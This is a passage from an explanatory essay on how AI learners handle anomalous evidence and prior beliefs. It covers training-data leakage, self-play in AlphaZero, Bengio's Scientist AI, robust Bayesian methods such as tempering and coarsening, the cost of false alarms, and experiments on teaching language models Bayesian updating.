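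Luo and colleagues tried harder than most to keep later text out of their training data. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from their 54 billion tokens. For instruction training, they accepted an answer only if all its words, apart from a short list of exceptions such as "the", came from a source document written before 1913. Even so, the model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to journals that had started before 1913. The archive had dated later volumes of these journals by the year of the first, so the volumes were included in the training data.

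Measured leakage was low, but a model can have been trained on leaked facts that it fails to recall. Under a lenient standard, one version of TypewriterLM could describe 20.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.6% of those after it. If it recalled leaked events as readily as legitimate ones, about 3% of the later events were in its training data. The same calculation for Talkie, using 53.3% and 0.9%, gives about 1.7%. These estimates are rough because leaked events probably appear less often in the text, which would make the true share higher, while some answers counted as leaks may be good guesses from the wording of the question, which would make it lower.

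Leakage also matters more for a theory than for a list of events, because one clear passage might be enough to help a model produce the theory. A 1,000-token explanation of general relativity would be one part in 54 million of TypewriterLM's training text. The model probably wouldn't learn the theory from reading it once, but the passage could make the right idea much easier to produce.

The possibility of leaked text limits what a success could prove, just as a possible instrument fault limits what a strange reading can prove. Let f be the probability that a model unable to find the theory itself would succeed because of leaked text. The likelihood ratio in favour of a real discovery is then at most 1/f. With f = 5%, success multiplies the odds by at most 20, so odds of 1 to 100 would rise to at most 1 to 5. Researchers could reduce f by searching the training text for traces of the theory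 and by asking the model about closely related events, such as the 1919 eclipse expedition that tested the theory. They could also give the model measurements from a world with altered physics, since no leaked book contains those laws.

If a small model failed Hassabis's test, that would be weak evidence that its old beliefs were the cause, because a model that small would probably fail anyway. Suppose a small model with a near-dogmatic belief in Newton would fail 99.9% of the time, and an equally small model with a much weaker one would fail 99% of the time. A failure then favours the near-dogmatic belief by a ratio of only 1.01, which is almost no evidence. Researchers could help separate the two causes by giving the vintage model and its modern twin the same unfamiliar result, explained in language both understand. A general lack of ability should lower both models' performance about equally,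 whereas old beliefs should lower only the vintage model's.

### Games without human examples

Training without any human text has worked very well in board games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

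Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p(a) for each move a and a forecast v of the result. A search program uses these to explore possible continuations, which yields better move probabilities π(a). After the game, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (The full formula also includes a small penalty on large weights.) The network thus learns to forecast who wins and to choose at once the moves that it would otherwise need a search to find.

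Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. This is good evidence that imitation alone limits how well a network can play. The network trained on human games didn't go on to learn from games of its own, so the result doesn't show that human examples would have blocked further progress.

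A year later, the same approach produced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in separate training runs, starting from the rules of each game. After nine hours of training in chess, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, winning 155 and losing 6.

Nature is harder to learn than Go because the learner isn't given the rules or a score. A program that knows the rules of Go can simulate any game exactly, so its practice is quick and always correct. A physicist can simulate a compound only with the theory she already has. A simulator built on accepted theory would never show zero resistance at a temperature where that theory rules it out, so an agent that practised in it would learn that the effect doesn't occur. Real experiments avoid this problem but are slow. At one a day, 4.9 million experiments would take over 13,000 years.

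AlphaZero learned Go without human examples, but people had given it the complete and correct rules of the game. A game of Go also ends with an undisputed winner, whereas no instrument can show that a theory is true, and a theory that fits every measurement so far may fail on the next. The possible moves in Go are fixed too, at no more than 362 in any position, but the right theory may need a concept that nobody has defined.

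### Building physical concepts from measurements

Some systems form concepts from measurements alone. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2020), Iten, Metger and colleagues trained a network that had to compress its observations into a few internal numbers before answering a question. They gave it the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from the earth and had it predict where the two would appear later. The internal numbers came to correspond to the angles of the earth and Mars as seen from the sun. The network had been given no text about astronomy, and it arrived at a sun-centred description because that description makes the motion simple.

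AI-Newton, which Fang, Jian and colleagues presented in 2025, produces explicit formulas. It receives noisy measurements from 46 simulated experiments with objects such as balls and springs, but no physical theory. It searches for short formulas that hold throughout an experiment, turns useful combinations into new concepts, and checks whether a law from one experiment holds in others. For example, it can define something equivalent to mass from how far an object stretches a spring, then use that quantity to describe collisions. It recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

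The system wasn't trained on physics books, but its designers chose the experiments and the mathematical operations it can use to build formulas. Those choices define its hypothesis space. If a law needs an operation that the system lacks and can't construct, the system's prior for that law is zero.

A preference for short formulas is also a prior. Suppose a formula is a string of symbols from a set of 16, and each extra symbol divides its prior probability by 16. A correction that adds six symbols to a familiar law then starts at odds of about 17 million to 1 against. Eight independent observations, each favouring the correction by a likelihood ratio of 10, would overcome those odds, so this prior delays learning only slightly. But when measurements are few, it would favour a simple wrong law over a slightly more complicated right one. A learner without human text still has expectations,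 and they may be less useful than human ones, since the language models in PhysGym solved fewer problems when the researchers hid what the variables meant.

### Good orbits without Newton's law

A model can predict accurately without having the right concepts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in a very large number of simulated solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. It predicted the orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, and searched for the short formula that best fitted the forces it predicted. The formulas they found, as 张 also reports, were incorrect and differed between planetary systems.

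A simple case shows how a system can predict an orbit without any notion of force. If a planet moves in a circle at constant speed, its horizontal position x at equally spaced times satisfies

x(next) = 2 cos(θ) x(now) − x(before)

where θ is the angle the planet covers in each interval. A learner can estimate θ from the first few positions and predict the rest exactly. The formula contains no mass, no distance from the sun and no gravity, so it can't say what would happen if the planet moved outwards or the sun became heavier. Newton's law answers both questions because it connects the angle to the distance and the mass.

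A model that relies on such patterns could also miss an anomaly that it predicts perfectly. Mercury's orbit turns by about 574 arcseconds per century. In Newtonian theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 531 of these, leaving the 43 that Einstein explained. A model that had only learned Mercury's pattern would predict all 574 and detect no anomaly. Noticing the 43 arcseconds that Newtonian theory fails to explain requires knowing that it predicts 531.

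The transformer's mistake can't come from human preconceptions, because it was trained on no human text. Vafa and colleagues also gave several language models from 2025 some of the forces in a solar system and asked them to predict others. The models' predictions didn't follow Newton's law either, although any of them could have stated it. A model may contain structure that a little extra training fails to bring out, but a laboratory needs a model that uses the law on a new task, and these models didn't.

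Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, concludes that a scientific AI must combine human knowledge, real-world data and the ability to manipulate mathematical objects. 张 reports that he also wants researchers to judge such AIs by the simplicity and range of their theories as well as the accuracy of their predictions. That would help with the orbits, since a single law for all the orbital systems is simpler and broader than a separate law for each.

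### Treating text as testimony

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a way to keep human text without adopting the beliefs in it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues outline a system they call Scientist AI. One part proposes theories that would explain the available data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories:

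P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) P(theory | data)

Scientist AI has no goals of its own and is meant to explain the world without acting in it. The proposal mainly addresses the danger of AI agents, but its treatment of text bears directly on anomalies. If a document states that no material can lose its resistance at a certain temperature, an ordinary language model learns to produce that sentence. Scientist AI would record only that somebody wrote it, then look for the best explanation of why they did, such as that the statement is true or that the writer copied it from somebody who was wrong.

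A learner can greatly overestimate the evidence for a claim if it ignores that writers copy one another. Suppose 1,000 textbooks repeat the claim about resistance, and all of them took it from a single review whose author was 10 times as likely to make the claim if it was true. A learner that treats the books as independent sources gets a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in favour of the claim, far too large for a few laboratory readings to overcome. A learner that treats them as copies gets a ratio of 10. If it started with even odds, a single zero reading with a likelihood ratio of 50 would then leave it favouring a real effect by 5 to 1. In a real case, the experiments behind the accepted theory would be much stronger evidence than the review, but the learner would be weighing those experiments rather than the number of people who mention them.

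To judge whether a claim in human text is true, a system has to know why people wrote it, and text alone may not settle that. The hypotheses "the claim is true and the authors checked it" and "the claim is false and the authors all repeat one mistake" can predict exactly the same text. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1, so the answer depends entirely on the prior. Measurements can distinguish the two hypotheses. Dated text can too, because a learner that knows what experts firmly believed in 1900 and what experiments later found can estimate how often such confidence was misplaced.

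Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't report a working system. Calculating the exact posterior over all theories is impossible in practice, so the plan relies on neural networks to approximate it. A poor approximation could bring back the overconfidence that the design is meant to avoid. Zahavy's objection would also apply, because something still has to propose the right theory before the evidence can favour it.

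Another criticism is that Scientist AI lacks agency. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), before Bengio's proposal, that systems which choose their own actions will outperform systems that only answer questions, partly because they can choose which data to learn from. This matters a lot for anomalies because the decisive evidence usually comes from an experiment that somebody designs after seeing the strange result. Scientist AI could recommend that experiment, but people would have to be willing to spend a day on a measurement they expect to fail.

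## Statistical methods that keep a learner correctable, and what they cost

A learner can start with prior knowledge and still be correctable. A heavy-tailed prior, for example, lets it use that knowledge but give way to strong evidence. Other methods widen the prior, give the data less weight, or flag data that fit none of the learner's hypotheses. All of these methods make the learner either slower to reach the truth or more likely to reach false conclusions.

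### Contaminated priors

A learner that doesn't fully trust its prior π can replace it with

(1 − ε)π + εq

where q is another distribution and ε is the degree of distrust. The rigid Beta prior with a millionth of its probability spread evenly was a mixture of this kind, with one fixed q. In 1986 the statisticians James Berger and Mark Berliner studied what to do when nobody knows q. The learner calculates the posterior for a whole class of possible q and reports the lowest and highest answers.

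Suppose π gives the zero-resistance effect odds of 1 to a million, ε is 1%, and q can be anything. Each independent zero reading is 50 times more probable if the effect is real.

| Zero readings | Lowest probability of a real effect | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 96% |
| 3 | 11% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 86% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 99.7% | almost 100% |

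After two readings, a learner that used only π would report about 0.25% and might stop there. Allowing a 1% doubt about the prior widens this to a range from 0.25% to 96%, which is enough to reverse the conclusion and is a good reason to measure again. By the fifth reading, q hardly affects the result.

The method gives the learner a range of answers but no way to choose which one to act on, and nobody can measure ε. The highest answers also come from a q that puts all its weight on whatever fits the data best, a belief few people would actually hold. Berger and Berliner therefore also looked at narrower classes, such as priors with a single peak.

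Contamination can't fully repair a dogmatic prior either. If π gives the effect a probability of zero, some q will do the same, so the lowest probability in the class stays at zero after every reading while the highest approaches 100%. And if the readings are treated as independent under every prior in the class, a loose wire will distort all the results. Jewson notes that statisticians can vary the model of the data in a similar way, but that formal analyses of this kind are rare.

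### Sets of priors that never learn

A class of priors can also be too wide. Suppose a learner allows every prior probability strictly between 0 and 1 for an effect, then sees evidence that favours the effect by 10¹⁰⁰ to 1. A prior that gave the effect odds of 1 to 10²⁰⁰ now gives it odds of 1 to 10¹⁰⁰, which is still almost zero. However strong the evidence is, the class includes priors low enough to offset it, so the reported range stays at 0 to 1, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

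A learner that starts with a set of priors can learn only if the set excludes priors that would take a very large amount of data to shift. For a coin, the learner could allow every Beta(a, b) prior in which a + b is at most 2, so that no prior counts for more than two flips. After 80 heads in 100 flips, its estimates of the probability of heads then run from 80/102 to 82/102, or 0.78 to 0.80. Without that limit, they would still cover everything between 0 and 1. But the limit is an assumption about how much anyone could already know, and the learner can't derive it from the data.

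Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, uses sets of probability distributions to deal with a truth outside the hypothesis space. A hypothesis can be incomplete, for example by specifying that every second reading will be zero and leaving the others open. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result across all the possibilities the hypothesis allows. This can give guarantees even if no hypothesis describes the whole world, but only about regularities that some hypothesis describes. Planning for the worst case can also make the agent very cautious.

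### Tempering

Tempering leaves the prior alone and makes the data count for less:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

The exponent η is called the learning rate. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and at η = 0 the learner never leaves its prior. In logarithms,

log posterior odds = log prior odds + η × log likelihood ratio

Tempering makes a learner slower to become certain of a false hypothesis. The learner in the earlier example considered only 50% and 90% as the chance of heads, when the truth was 60%. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, its odds were about 10¹²⁶ to 1 in favour of a fair coin. With η = 0.01, they would be about 18 to 1. The fair coin still leads, because tempering never changes which of two hypotheses the data favour.

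However, tempering also strengthens the prior relative to the data. At η = 1, four zero readings overcome prior odds of 1 to a million. At η = 0.4 it takes nine, and at η = 0.1 it takes 36. At η = 0.5, the likelihood ratio needed to reach even odds is squared, so prior odds of 1 to a million are as hard to overcome as odds of 1 to 10¹² would be for an ordinary Bayesian. Tempering therefore helps when the model of the data is wrong, but makes the problem worse when the prior stops the learner from accepting a discovery.

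The difficulty is choosing η. The obvious idea is to treat η as one more unknown and apply Bayes' rule to it, but Grünwald and van Ommen found that this didn't temper nearly enough in their curve-fitting experiments. Their own method, SafeBayes, chooses the η that would have predicted best along the way. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, give the score that it minimises, which for a list of hypotheses h is

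S(η) = Σᵢ Σₕ P_η(h | earlier observations) × [−log P(observation i | h)]

For each candidate η, the method goes through the data in order. Before each observation, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones. It then measures how badly each hypothesis predicts the next observation and weights that error by the hypothesis's posterior probability.

This score penalises disagreement among the hypotheses. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two hypotheses that give the next observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their blended forecast is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69 nats, but the average of their separate losses is 1.20 nats. SafeBayes therefore doesn't favour the blend of wiggly curves that misled ordinary Bayes in the curve-fitting example. With 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well. In other experiments, it did almost as well as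 ordinary Bayes when the model was correct.

It can't help with the first strange reading, though, because with only one observation the score depends only on the prior and is the same for every η.

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other rules for choosing η by measuring how often a range with a stated probability of, say, 95% actually contains the best value the model allows. In some examples all four rules did well, and in others the model was too wrong for any of them to fix. A rule designed to make this frequency match the stated probability tended to do best, so the right η depends partly on what the posterior will be used for.

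### Coarsening

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that the model describes ideal data and that the real data are a slightly corrupted version. The learner then shouldn't condition on the exact data. It should condition on the ideal data lying within some small distance of them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since nobody knows the right distance, they give it an exponential distribution with an average of 1/α. The result is close to tempering with

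η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

where n is the number of observations. Together the n observations count as n/(1 + n/α), which is close to n for small samples and never exceeds α.

In their example, a laboratory wants to know if some outcome occurs exactly half the time, but suspects that mistakes could shift the observed share by about 0.02. They therefore set α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. Suppose the laboratory starts with even odds between "exactly half" and "some other rate", and 51% of 100,000 trials show the outcome. Ordinary Bayes gives "exactly half" a probability of about 1 in 2 million, while the coarsened posterior gives it 96%. If the share is 56%, the coarsened posterior drops to about 0.4%, so the method can still detect a large departure from one half.

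If sloppy trials caused the shift to 51%, then 96% is a much better answer than 1 in 2 million, but the laboratory will never find out if the true rate is 51%. The coarsened posterior also never becomes certain. Even with endless trials at 56%, "exactly half" would keep a probability of about 0.3%. Miller and Dunson consider this appropriate, because more data of the same kind can't reveal how the data were corrupted.

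For the zero-resistance compound, coarsening can make a small prior impossible to overcome. Overcoming odds of 1 to a million takes about 3.5 readings' worth of evidence. The laboratory needs six readings to reach that with α = 10 and 31 with α = 4, but with α = 3 no number of readings is enough. A possible instrument fault sets the same kind of limit, and the remedy is similar. Two instruments are unlikely to corrupt their data in the same way, so the laboratory could coarsen each instrument's readings separately and then combine them.

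Coarsening is more useful against false discoveries. Miller and Dunson simulated data from two groups with slightly lopsided distributions and fitted a model that assumed symmetrical groups. With more data, ordinary Bayesian inference kept adding groups to account for the lopsidedness, while the coarsened posterior settled on two. A system that reports a new kind of particle whenever its model fits slightly badly makes the same mistake as ordinary Bayesian inference did here.

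Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) criticise coarsening and propose an alternative in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*. They say that finding a suitable α can mean repeating an intensive computation dozens of times. They also found that coarsening, which has no formal guarantee of correctness, can fail in simple situations.

### Checking whether the data fit at all

A learner can also check whether the data are surprising under all its assumptions taken together. In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed calculating the probability of the data averaged over the whole prior, then calculating how often data at least that improbable would occur if those assumptions were correct.

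The earlier learner had a normal prior centred at 0 and an instrument that read 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. Its posterior settled at 5 and was no wider than after an expected reading, so it gave no warning. Box's check does give a clear warning, because it compares the reading with the model's predictions from before the measurement. The predictions were centred at 0 with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A reading of 10 is about seven standard deviations away, and the chance of one at least that far from 0 was about 1.5 × 10⁻¹².

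The warning doesn't show what is wrong. Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov (2006) separated the two main possibilities by checking the model of the data first and the prior second. Suppose ten readings cluster around 10 with a spread of about 1. These readings would be ordinary if the true value were 10, so the model of the data passes. Their average is more than nine standard deviations from what the prior predicts, so the prior conflicts with the data. Now suppose five readings are 0 and five are 20. No single true value would make these readings ordinary, so the model of the data fails, and the problem can't yet be attributed to the prior. A single reading has no spread to check, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

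The economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule in 2012 for responding to such a surprise. The agent keeps several complete priors, each with a weight, and works with one of them. It uses Bayes' rule as long as events have a probability above some threshold under that prior. If an event falls below the threshold, the agent multiplies each prior's weight by the probability that the prior gave the event. It then switches to the prior with the highest product and updates that one.

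Suppose the working prior rules out the zero-resistance effect completely and has a weight of 0.999, while another prior gives the effect an even chance and has a weight of 0.001. The agent reconsiders its prior when the data have a probability below one in a thousand under it. Two zero readings would both have to be false under the working prior, which has a probability of 1/2,500, so the agent reconsiders. It multiplies each prior's weight by the probability that prior gives the readings. The result is 0.0004 for the working prior and 0.0005 for the other, so the agent switches. Bayes' rule would have kept the effect's probability at zero under the working prior, but under the new one the same readings put it at 99.96%.

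That jump is too large. A Bayesian who averaged the two priors by their weights would give the effect a 56% probability after the same two readings. Ortoleva's agent goes much further because it drops the working prior once it switches. The result also depends on what counts as an event, which someone has to decide in advance. If the agent judges each reading separately, it never switches, because each false zero has a probability of 2%. If it judges exact records, any sequence of 20 fair coin flips would make it reconsider, because each sequence has a probability of about one in a million.

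Neither the checks nor Ortoleva's rule can supply a hypothesis that the learner doesn't have. Pu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization*, use a language model for this step. Their system, PiEvo, works with a list of general principles and flags results that its best principle predicts badly. A result counts as anomalous if

1 − exp(−distance from the prediction in standard deviations)

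exceeds a threshold. A result three standard deviations off scores 0.95. Anomalies prompt the language model to propose a new principle, and PiEvo then recalculates the probability of every principle from all the data so far.

One test task was to design microscopic coils that respond strongly to circularly polarised light, with 24 simulated experiments. PiEvo's best designs reached 96.4% of the theoretical maximum on average, compared with 85.9% when it couldn't add principles. This is a clear gain, but it measures how good the designs are, not whether the principles are true. PiEvo also gives a new principle full credit for the data that prompted it, which Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule forbids.

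### What false alarms cost

Suppose a laboratory collects 10,000 anomalies, of which 10 are real discoveries. A permissive rule accepts 90% of the real discoveries and 5% of the other anomalies. It therefore accepts 9 real discoveries and about 500 false ones, so less than 2% of what it accepts is real.

A rule that calls every anomaly an error would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the rule that allows for discoveries. A developer who looks only at accuracy will therefore prefer the first rule, even though it can never identify a discovery.

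If following up a false alarm takes a week, 500 of them take almost ten years of one person's work, or about 55 weeks per real discovery. That may be well worth it for a new superconductor but not for a slightly better glue. Retesting reduces this time a lot. The figures in the table depend on the assumption that each test has the same error rates and that the errors are independent.

| Anomaly must pass | Real ones accepted | False ones accepted | Share that is real |
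|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| Two tests | 8 | 25 | 24% |
| Three tests | 7 | 1 | 85% |

The second and third rounds need only about 540 further tests because the first round already removed most of the errors. A laboratory can therefore use a loose rule to decide what to retest and a strict one to decide what to believe, although this misses two more of the real discoveries.

The figures are too optimistic if some faults produce the same false reading every time. If 100 of the 500 false alarms come from such faults, repeating the tests on the same equipment will never remove them, and they will outnumber the real discoveries by more than ten to one.

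### Keeping a language model's beliefs outside the model

These formulas need an explicit prior, and nobody can write one down for a language model. But a separate program can keep an explicit list of hypotheses and use the model only for parts of the work. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BED-LLM*, mainly with Twenty Questions, a game in which a player tries to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions.

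At each turn, the language model suggests a varied batch of candidates. The program asks it how probable each past answer would be if a given candidate were correct, and removes any candidate that makes one of those answers too improbable. The rest get equal probability. The model then suggests questions, and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain:

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the candidate were known

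A repeat measurement on the same meter shows why both terms matter. Suppose the two remaining explanations for a zero reading are a superconductor and a persistent fault in the meter, and they are equally likely. Both predict another zero, so repeating the measurement gives no information. A second meter would read zero for a superconductor but only one time in 50 if the first meter were faulty, so using it gives, on average, about 0.93 bits of information out of a possible 1.

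Across six models and three categories, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply asking the model to play. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates, including those for a version that chose questions the same way but relied on the model's own beliefs after reading the conversation.

| | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model plays directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
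| Information gain, model's own beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Information gain, filtered list | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The separate list accounts for most of the improvement. Choudhury and colleagues found that without it, models often proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers and became confident too soon. The gain may now be smaller, because they tested older models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that newer models that could reason before answering updated much better on their own.

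A laboratory would have to change two parts of the method. Equal probabilities are reasonable for animals, but they would make a loose wire and a new law of physics equally likely. The filter also deletes hypotheses, so one faulty reading can remove the true explanation. Because the program rechecks every candidate against the whole record, that explanation can't return until someone corrects the reading. A laboratory should lower a hypothesis's probability instead of deleting it. Even then, the list can contain only hypotheses that the model or a person proposes.

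### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

Developers can also train a model to update its beliefs better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights and then saw which one the user preferred. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly to the 624 possible users was right 81% of the time after the last round. Models without this training hardly improved after the first round.

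The researchers then trained three small open models in two ways. One version learned from an assistant that always gave the correct answer, and the other learned from the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes. The table shows accuracy after the last round for flights and hotels. The shopping task used real products, and neither version was trained on hotels or shopping.

| Gemma 2 9B | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
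|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The model learned more from the Bayesian's mistakes than from the right answers. Nobody could have worked out the correct answer in the first round from the evidence so far, whereas a reasonable wrong guess reflects what that evidence supports. If this carries over to science, developers should train models on what a careful researcher would have concluded at each stage of an investigation, as well as on how it turned out.

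In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the version trained on Bayesian guesses made the exact Bayesian choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. They then estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal state and calculated the best choice from those beliefs. The calculated choices matched the exact Bayesian choice more often than the model's own choices did, by 2 percentage points for the first version and 9 for the second. The first version was therefore already using its beliefs well, and most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves.

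This training hasn't yet been tried with a strong prior. The Bayesian program started by treating every user as equally likely, so the models never had to give up a firm belief. Results with human users suggest this matters. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights, but they didn't learn from what a particular person chose. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether the method would help larger models or ones that reason in words. A direct extension would be to train models on invented sciences in which an established law is sometimes false, with a Bayesian program showing how quickly to abandon that law.

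### Hidden names and independent replication

A researcher can hide what the variables mean, which switches off part of a model's prior without requiring anyone to write it down. Doing this routinely would hurt performance, since it roughly halved Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate in PhysGym, but it also let two models solve the rotating-tube problem. A laboratory could run each analysis with and without the variables' meanings and examine any case where the answers differ. Nobody seems to have measured how many real and false anomalies this would find.

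Independent replication doesn't require access to the model's prior. The second team or agent should receive the sample and the procedure but not the first result or the suspected explanation, because either could influence how it treats a strange reading. The second team or agent also needs different equipment. Asking a second language model to reread the same data is cheaper but much weaker, since models trained on similar text tend to flag the same things as surprising. If a second model repeated 90% of the first one's mistakes, 450 of the 500 false alarms would remain, whereas a separate instrument with independent errors and a 5% false-alarm rate would leave 25.
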